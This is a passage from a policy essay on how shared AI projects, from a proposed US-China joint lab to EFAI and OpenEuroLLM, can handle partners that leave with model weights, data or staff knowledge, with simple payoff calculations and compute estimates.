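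The remaining partners may ask the leaver to delete its copy. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain the difficulty by comparing an encrypted file to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can no longer get at its contents, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy, which they can decrypt if they later get the key.

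Quantum physics allows an exception. Broadbent and Islam store information in qubits, such as single particles of light, which the recipient can measure in either of two ways. Measuring a qubit one way destroys the information the other measurement would have revealed, and nobody can copy a qubit in an unknown state.

1. The sender prepares a random mixture of type A and type B qubits, each readable by its own kind of measurement, and keeps the types secret.
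2. The sender uses the values of the type A qubits to scramble the message.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the type B way and sends back the results.
4. The sender checks the results for the type B qubits. If they are right, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the type A values too, and can't read the message even if it later gets the key.

Certified deletion would do little for a shared model, because the proof works only if the recipient deletes the file before getting the key. A partner that has run the model has already decrypted it into ordinary numbers, which it can copy. The method might eventually suit a backup that a partner stored but never opened, although nobody can yet keep qubits intact for years. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a way for someone with only an ordinary computer to upload the data,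 but this doesn't help once a partner has decrypted the weights.

Proofs about what software has done have a similar gap. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes how a device's owner can prove that it has correctly altered a model to remove the influence of certain data, without revealing the weights. The owner may still have an archived copy of the earlier version, and the paper doesn't claim to rule this out.

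A more practical approach is to monitor for copying from the start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable into and out of a data centre, which would record a short fingerprint of all the data that passed. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The partners would have to install the taps before the weights arrived, and would still need guards to stop people walking out with a hard drive.

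Regulators who order companies to delete models have mostly relied on the companies' word. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview willing employees. The company's compliance report a year later shows only that it swore it had destroyed the models, although the law firm Mintz (2024) cites the report as evidence that such orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

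In a more recent and even less reassuring case, the AI company Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted three million photos it received from a dating site in 2014, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on the photos, but it didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. A sworn statement from a minister would be weaker evidence than a company's certification to the FTC, because a company risks prosecution if it lies to the FTC, and a government that lies to its former partners risks much less.

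### Adapted models, staff and secrets

The Everalbum order is more useful as a guide to drafting. It covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so the company could not keep a model by training it further and renaming it. A shared project could use the same wording to cover adapted versions of its model, and add distilled versions. The project should not copy the order's exception for material that a government agency asks the company to keep, because a departing government could make the request itself.

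Applied strictly, such a clause might force a country to switch off hundreds of adapted models in its courts and tax offices on the day it left. The project has a similar problem with the leaver's data, which it can't easily remove from its models. The two sides could therefore license each other, so that the leaver could keep its adapted models in public service but not sell their weights, and the project could keep using models trained on the leaver's data.

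Staff knowledge is harder to divide. matthewdwhite reports in *Eight Days in China* that in April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its $2–3 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers. Manus engineers had already joined Meta's AI team. The companies could reverse the payment, but they could not undo what the engineers had learned or taught their colleagues.

Some of that knowledge may be very valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. An engineer could explain such an idea in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues also quote an Amazon research chief who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop a frontier model. If ten of those people worked for a shared project, their choice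 of employer might matter more than the leaver's frozen copy.

But a departing government may not get its people back. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found 87 still at American institutions and only ten at Chinese ones. These researchers had chosen to emigrate, so engineers on loan from a ministry would probably return more often. The project could offer those engineers jobs when their government left, which seems kinder and easier to enforce than forbidding them to work elsewhere.

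Secrecy duties should continue after a partner leaves, but they can last for different periods. A training method may be worth protecting for two or three years, until competitors discover it, while details of the project's security should stay secret for as long as the project uses them. A departing partner must also keep guarding any weights it has, at its own expense. Because it no longer benefits from the project's success, the remaining partners could encourage this by paying for its share in instalments and stopping if it refuses inspections or leaks the model.

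### Withdrawal from a ban on superintelligence

The most demanding withdrawal article is in a draft treaty designed to stop anyone building superintelligence. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* publishes the draft, and Scher and colleagues' agreement is a later version of it. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems. In particular, it must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

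The state could still face enforcement after leaving. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, the members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires only 90 days' notice. They also concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

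A shared project could not adopt the whole article, because its members join to have advanced AI. France would be unlikely to sign an agreement that required it to destroy its chips if it left. The threat of force would also make no sense in a dispute between commercial partners.

Checking what the leaver can do, rather than what it has deleted, would also work well for an AI project, because inspectors can count chips and weights are of little use without chips. The project could take back the chips it owns, or put them in a third country from the start, as Scher and colleagues suggest for members worried about withdrawals. Requiring the leaver to cooperate with inspectors during the notice period would also help. But the project should stop sending new weights and methods as soon as a partner gives notice, or the partner would have a year to collect everything it wanted.

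### When leaving pays

A simple calculation shows when a copy makes leaving attractive. The numbers are purely illustrative. A partner gets a benefit of 10 each year from the project's newest model and pays 4. It values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, the year after's at 0.9², and so on. The value of staying forever is

6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

If the partner leaves with a copy, it stops paying, but the copy loses value as better models appear. If the copy keeps a fraction *r* of its value each year, leaving is worth

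10 + 10 × 0.9*r* + 10 × (0.9*r*)² + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9*r*).

| Value the copy keeps each year | Worth of leaving | Penalty needed to make staying as good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | None |
| 80% | 36 | None |
| 92.6% | 60 | None (break-even) |
| 95% | 69 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 |

While models are improving quickly, the partner stays to get the next one. If progress slows, its old copy remains almost as good as the newest model, so the yearly payment buys very little. An agreement that works well during rapid progress could therefore collapse once progress slows, even if nobody has broken a rule.

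A partner that can improve its copy alone is even harder to keep in the project. If it can match the project's models by spending 2 a year, leaving is worth (10 − 2) / (1 − 0.9) = 80, and the penalty must be at least 20 to deter it. Without a penalty, the partner gains by leaving whenever it can keep up for less than the 4 it pays as a member. This risk grows as AI systems take over more AI research, because a partner with enough chips could use the copied model to develop its successor.

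A short-sighted government may leave even when fast progress quickly erodes the value of its copy. If the copy loses half its value each year, leaving is the better choice for a partner that values next year at less than about 57% of this year. A government facing an election might well discount the future that heavily.

One departure can also lead to others. Suppose five such partners share a yearly cost of 20, and their copies keep 90% of their value each year. Leaving is worth about 53 to each partner, which is less than staying, so none of them wants to go. If one leaves anyway, perhaps after a change of government, the other four must pay 5 each to keep the project at the same size. The value of staying then falls to 50, and all four would do better to leave.

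Requiring a year's notice helps somewhat to deter leaving. If the leaver must pay for that year but receives no new versions, leaving is worth 4 less, and the penalty needed to deter it in the 95% case falls from 9 to 5. The penalty could be the loss of a deposit or of cheap chip time. A generous payment for the leaver's share has the opposite effect. If the copy halves in value each year, any payment above 42 would make it profitable to leave, collect the money and secretly keep the copy.

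*IAEA Solution* (2022) points out that many models of repeated cooperation leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that last from one period to the next. Those models can make cooperation look too secure, because the threat to stop sharing is weaker against a partner that already has a stock. The calculation here is also simplified. It assumes that the leaver has enough chips to run its copy, and a partner without them would gain much less from leaving.

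### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

The problem is most serious for a laboratory owned by two rivals. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China merge two of their best AI companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab called "OpenSeek". They argue that racing is dangerous because the losing side might face domination or destruction, and so might attack before the race ends. They also reject disarmament, because giving up advanced AI would mean losing new medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like schools.

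Goldstein and Salib's solution depends on the fact that models can be copied at no cost, which also makes exit difficult. The leader could let its rival catch up at any time by sharing its model. But neither government would trust the other to share its best model, so both would use a joint lab that was better than any other. The lab would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two countries would split the chips for running it roughly equally. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib add that the lab could have an American and a Chinese chief executive, with equal control for both governments.

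Neither article includes exit terms, and the design would make leaving unusually easy. Each country would have a version of the model, half the chips for running it, and engineers who knew how the other side worked. In terms of the earlier calculation, both partners could improve their copies alone. If one side left, the remaining half might no longer be the best lab in the world, and so lose its main attraction.

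The best time for a partner to leave would be just after a breakthrough that only its own engineers understood. Goldstein and Salib recognise that a race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. If AI starts to speed up its own development, even a lead of a few months could make leaving worthwhile.

A partner might also withdraw without announcing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models cheating on such agreements as all or nothing, but notes that real states can refuse a particular inspection or quietly do some research of their own. In a joint lab, one government could keep its best engineers at home and send the others.

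Goldstein and Salib's arguments support a fairly good reply. Both countries would have the same model, so neither could take it away from the other by leaving. They would restart the race almost level, and Goldstein and Salib think that extra effort gains least when rivals are level, because the other side can match it. A country that left would therefore give up a reliable partnership for a race it had no special reason to expect to win.

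But the two countries would be equal only in models. The United States has roughly five to seven times as much AI compute as China, depending on the estimate, and could train the next model faster. China would have learned American methods, and the United States could not take that knowledge back. Each government might think the other had got the better deal. An equal split of the chips would strengthen the American objection, since the United States could not recover them from Chinese territory.

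Another reply is that both sides might fear a race too much to leave. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, compares building superintelligence with a pause in which nobody builds it. Suppose that a pause is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and losing control of AI is worth −9. If the chance of losing control is *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 1 − 10*q*. That is negative when *q* is above 10%, so each side would rather pause if it is confident that the other will.

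The risk of losing control of AI deters a country less from leaving a joint lab than from leaving a pause, because the lab's members would be building advanced AI anyway. Suppose the lab has a 6% chance of losing control, and a country that leaves has a 12% chance but wins otherwise. If an even balance of power is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9, then staying is worth −0.54 and leaving is worth −0.2. The country would leave the lab, although it would prefer a pause to taking the 12% risk. Only the extra risk from leaving deters it, so the lab would have to be much safer than a race to keep its members.

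Goldstein and Salib also rely on transparency. They argue that the largest training projects are conspicuous and that the two governments need to monitor only the best models. They cite New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, but concede that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inspections are also less useful if a small, efficient training run can now produce a frontier model.

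The partners could reduce the danger by starting with less valuable work, such as safety testing, and sharing more only as each side kept its promises. They could also put the lab's machines in a third country, keep the newest weights there under a divided key, and let both governments use the model remotely. This would make it harder to leave with the results, but it would be less reassuring than the original plan, because neither country would have a copy of the newest model if the host or the other partner cut off its access.

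The proposal has become less politically feasible since 2025. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China has spent the year building a rival body for AI governance and betting on open models. China's order to undo the Manus purchase suggests that it would be reluctant to let DeepSeek's engineers join an American company. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) recommends something much smaller, a working group of technical experts on the risks of open-weight models. If either government left the group, it would take away little that the other needed to keep secret, because the models are already public.

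## What the joint AI projects now under way have agreed

Most of the joint AI projects under way in late 2026 do not depend on keeping a shared model secret from former partners. Two of the European projects plan to publish their work, so a partner that leaves could still download it.

| Project | What the partners combine | What happens to the results | What a departing partner could take |
|---|---|---|---|
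| European Future AI Initiative | Public chip time and private money | Open research | Anything already public |
| OpenEuroLLM | Staff, an EU grant and public chip time | Open models | Anything already public |
| Project Tapestry | Training on data that each partner keeps | A shared base, with adapted versions that partners own | Its data and its own version |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Two companies' businesses | The companies own the models | The price of its shares |

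Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organisation's agreement in July 2026. The organisation would belong in this table only if its members also committed to funding and training models together, because cooperating on standards or on access to finished models would not require them to decide who owns a model.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), they will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners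 have pledged €800 million over five years.

The term "non-profit" determines what happens to a surplus but leaves a wide choice of legal forms. A French association and a Dutch foundation can both own property, but they come under different courts, and neither has CERN's immunity. The timetable narrows the choice somewhat. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, four to seven months after the launch. EuroHPC took ten months to become a legal person, so if EFAI keeps to its date, it will probably have to start under national law, under a contract, or inside an existing body.

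Paperjam's *IA* reports that the seven governments want to pool their supercomputers but have yet to agree exactly what each state will commit. Until they do, a state can hardly be in breach for contributing too little, and it can reduce its role without formally leaving. Luxembourg and Germany might also want very different terms, since Germany has far more machines to offer.

The public contribution may be worth more than the private one. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the public partners will provide 100 million GPU-hours a year (GPUs are the chips used for most AI training). The figure may be unreliable because the site's AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report and no human read it before publication. If it is right, and the private money arrives evenly at €160 million a year, the public contribution is worth more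 if the partners value a GPU-hour at over €1.60.

| Value of one GPU-hour | Public chip time per year | Private money per year | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | €100 million | €160 million | 38% |
| €1.60 | €160 million | €160 million | 50% |
| €2.00 | €200 million | €160 million | 56% |
| €3.00 | €300 million | €160 million | 65% |

If votes followed contributions, valuing chip time at €1 or €2 an hour could decide whether governments or companies had a majority. The price of chip time also falls as chips age, so governments could lose their majority by the third year while supplying the same number of hours. They could avoid this by fixing the public share of the votes at the start. EuroHPC has an independent expert certify contributions in kind, which would help with valuing chip time but would not stop its price from falling.

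The reports are also unclear about what the headline figure covers. Telecompaper gives initial funding of over €1 billion, while Paperjam counts more than €800 million of private money. The difference might be government cash or the estimated value of government chip time. Le Fil IA lists the GPU-hours separately from the billion, which would make the project larger. Whether governments are giving cash or chip time matters to a finance ministry, because chip time on a machine it has already bought costs it much less than new cash.

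A government can pledge only the computing time it controls. The Commission's participation could therefore be very valuable if it brings some of the EU's computing time on EuroHPC's machines, which no single member state could pledge.

Custody will probably stay with the national computing centres that run the machines. This is less worrying than in a secret project, since a centre that copies a model early gains only a few months if EFAI will publish it anyway. The host could still interrupt a training run if a weather service or a defence ministry needs the machine, and the laboratory may then lose several weeks even if it later gets back every hour of computing time.

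EFAI's openness also makes its rules harder to enforce. If a state promised 20 million hours of chip time a year and delivered 15 million, the others could not punish it by withholding results that anyone can download. They could give its researchers fewer posts, reduce its vote, or make it supply the missing hours later. If it supplied them later, it should owe more than 5 million hours, because the same chips would be worth less by then. A member also has little to lose by leaving, because it would keep the published research and take back its chip time. The others would therefore want enough notice to finish any training run that depended on that chip time.

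### What 100 million GPU-hours can train

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours is the same as about 11,400 chips running all year. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100. The older A100 chips in Leonardo, EuroHPC's machine in Bologna, run at about a third of that speed. If all the hours were on A100s, the total would be around 4.5 × 10²⁵.

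| Compute | GPU-hours | Chips running all year | Operations at H100 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM's December 2025 allocation | 10 million | 1,140 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| EFAI for one year | 100 million | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| A site with 100,000 chips for one year | 876 million | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

EFAI's annual compute allowance is enough to train three models like the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained in 2024 using about 31 million H100-hours. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so EFAI could in principle match one of those training runs by using most of a year's allowance.

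But a laboratory that did this would have almost no compute left for the experiments it needs to work out how to train the model. If EFAI spent a tenth of its compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, its largest run would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's runs were cheap partly because Anthropic had already found efficient methods, and EFAI would have to find such methods itself or wait for someone to publish them.

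The hours may also be inconvenient to use, because they would suit many medium-sized experiments much better than one very large training run. To use a year's allowance in a three-month run, EFAI would need about 46,000 chips at once, and Jupiter, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000. The laboratory could connect several supercomputers, but training over long distances is slower and the machines have different chips.

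Even with a single large site, the laboratory would need skilled people to use it. The private pledges of €160 million a year would pay for about 530 people at an average cost of €300,000 each, leaving nothing for data or equipment. That is enough staff for a respectable research institute, but the leading companies offer their best researchers several times €300,000.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle than European politicians sometimes suggest. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a Commission report that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. EFAI's 11,400 chips would draw about 16 megawatts including cooling, or 140,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost €14 million. American prices would save the project at most about €9 million a year, or 6% of its private funding.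 The price gap matters much more to a gigafactory with 100,000 chips.

Europe has also tended to divide its AI work among countries. In *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, Kostanic (2026) interviews the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, one of 59 founders and scientists who warned Brussels that Europe was losing the AI race. Sankowski blames countries working separately. If 35 national projects shared EFAI's chip-hours equally, each would get 2.9 million a year, enough to run about 330 chips continuously. Sankowski sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026), so one of the sharper critics of fragmentation can object if EFAI repeats it. But an advisory committee can't normally overrule governments, and the seven governments may each want the laboratory to work on their own language or with their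 own universities.

According to Le Fil IA, EFAI will study new kinds of AI architecture, including models of the physical world, instead of simply building a larger chatbot. This is a reasonable response to its lack of scale. The transformer reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, and a second discovery that large would let EFAI do with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations what would otherwise take 10²⁷.

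But EFAI intends to share its discoveries. If it published such an idea, American and Chinese developers could use it too, on many times more chips. Europe would benefit from better AI, and its companies might be the first to hire the people who understood the idea, but its position relative to theirs might hardly change. Governments that want scientific progress should be content with this. Governments that want independence from foreign suppliers have more reason to ask for a delay of perhaps six months before publication, so that European companies could work with the results first. The results would have to be kept secret until then, which would create some of the problems of custody and exit that an open laboratory avoids.

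### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is further along and much smaller. Twenty universities, companies and supercomputing centres began building open language models for Europe in February 2025. The budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU's Digital Europe programme pays €20.6 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. The members work under an EU grant agreement and a contract with one another, because the consortium is not a separate legal person.

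Most of OpenEuroLLM's chip time is not included in its budget. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines (LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain). It was the first AI project to get "strategic access" across several of EuroHPC's centres. At €2 an hour, the allocation would be worth about as much as the EU's cash grant. The consortium's members do not own the machines, and each computing centre has custody of whatever the members store there.

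The EU's standard grant agreement leaves ownership of the results with the participants, as in Horizon Europe, but makes them jointly responsible for the technical work. If one participant fails to do its part, the others have to arrange for someone else to do it, with no increase in the grant. This can be hard for a consortium of universities to do. If the member responsible for cleaning the Polish training data dropped out, for example, the others would have to find the money and a Polish-speaking team.

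Partners normally set the rules for voting, breach and departure in their own contract. Many EU research consortia start from a model contract called DESCA, although OpenEuroLLM's members may have agreed different terms. DESCA gives each member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority, so seven members of a twenty-member consortium could block a decision if everyone voted. A member can also veto a decision that would seriously harm its work or intellectual property.

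Under DESCA, a member in breach has 30 days to remedy it. If it fails and the breach is substantial, the other members can declare it in default and end its participation, and it cannot veto that decision. It then loses its right to use the other members' results. A member that leaves voluntarily with the others' consent keeps its rights only to results from before its departure. In both cases, the former member must keep licensing its own contributions to the remaining members.

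These terms are good, and better developed than those in most of the more ambitious proposals for shared AI projects. They distinguish an honest departure from a breach and prevent a departing member from taking back a component that everyone else depends on. They would still be too weak to protect secret frontier weights, because a defaulting member that loses its legal right to a model may well keep its copy. OpenEuroLLM mostly avoids this problem because it is building models for anyone to use.

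Foreign ownership of members is a less obvious risk. Silo, a Finnish company that AMD bought in 2024, co-led OpenEuroLLM at its launch. A European consortium can therefore have an American chipmaker's subsidiary among its leaders. This may do no harm in an open project, and AMD has useful expertise, but partners in a more sensitive project would need a rule on what happens when a foreign buyer acquires a member.

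The Commission also launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, which will fund a single project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Funding one team avoids dividing the money between twenty research agendas, but it gives the losing countries less reason to contribute chip time to the next round unless they get some rights in the winner's model.

### Who decides in an open project

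Johan Linåker, Cailean Osborne and colleagues interviewed the developers of 14 open language models to study how such projects divide authority. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), they found five ways of organising the work, from a single company's project to a grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor, with control much more centralised in some than in others. The developers also collaborated on much besides the models, including datasets, tests, software and access to compute.

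That range is useful because the partners in a shared project do not have to give one body authority over everything. A supercomputing centre can decide when a job runs without having a vote on the model's design. A university can own and maintain a dataset while a smaller technical team decides whether to train on it. EFAI's seven governments could approve an annual budget and the rules on publication and leave the choice of experiments to the scientists, since they would probably be too slow if they had to approve every large experiment.

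An open licence also makes disagreements less damaging. Developers who dislike a decision can take the published model and continue on their own if they can find enough compute. This works less well during training, when there is only one budget and no finished model to download. The agreement therefore needs to define clearly who has authority over training runs, even if everything afterwards is open.

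### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry's partners keep their own data, train a shared base model and own the versions they adapt from it. This arrangement resembles the *Airbus for AI* proposal but protects data more. For example, a health ministry could help train the base model without sending its patients' records abroad.

The usual method is federated learning, with a coordinator averaging the changes that the partners send back. Suppose one weight is 0.400 and three partners hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Their training would change the weight by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.04. Weighted by data, the average change is

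0.5 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.015,

so the new weight is 0.415. The coordinator does this for every weight, sends out the new model, and the partners begin the next round.

Each partner keeps its data at home but needs a full copy of the current weights to do its share of the training, so it could leave after any round with the latest version of the model. The method is therefore badly suited to a model the partners want to keep secret, but works well for a base model they are happy to publish.

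It doesn't protect the data perfectly either. Researchers have shown that the changes a partner sends back can reveal some of the material it trained on. The partners can use cryptography to hide their individual changes and reveal only the average, but this makes it harder for the coordinator to notice if one of them is sending bad changes, by mistake or to sabotage the model. Partners who trust one another should probably hide the changes, while those worried about sabotage may need a neutral inspector who can look at them.

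A departing partner that owns an adapted version can keep using it as long as its licence to the base model continues. It could not adapt the better base models that the others trained later. Because the partner never handed over its data, it could reuse that data without negotiating for its return.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The 2026 deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha shows that developers in two countries can combine without a treaty. Both companies sell AI mainly to businesses and governments. Their directors need much less time to decide what to train than seven governments would.

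Governments have less control over a company's AI project than they would over a shared one, even if they help to pay for it. In December 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity. A subsidy does not by itself give Canada a vote on the company's board or a copy of its models, so the government has to obtain any such rights in the funding contract.

Governments have some power over who owns these companies. Canada can review foreign investments on national security grounds. Germany can review, and in some cases block, a non-EU investor's purchase of 20% or more of the voting rights in a company that makes certain kinds of AI system. These powers could stop an unwelcome takeover, but they would not oblige the company to maintain a German product or reserve chips for Canadian hospitals.

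Government customers need to negotiate those protections themselves. A customer such as the state administration of Baden-Württemberg, to which Aleph Alpha has supplied AI software, should ask for several years of support after any change of owner and for the right to keep running the model on its own servers.

Eight European firms announced separate plans for joint projects the day after EFAI's launch, at the end of the same Paris conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity, and BMW, Mistral and Siemens plan to develop models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations. Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion.

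The vehicle models could easily produce a dispute over ownership. If BMW supplied crash data, Siemens supplied simulation software and Mistral supplied the base model, each could plausibly claim most of the finished product. BMW would not want Mistral to sell the result to Mercedes, while Mistral would earn much more if it could. This dispute is easier to settle for a narrow model than for a general one, because the companies can list the likely customers in advance. They could let BMW use the model first, allow sales to other carmakers after two years, and let Mistral reuse its training methods immediately.
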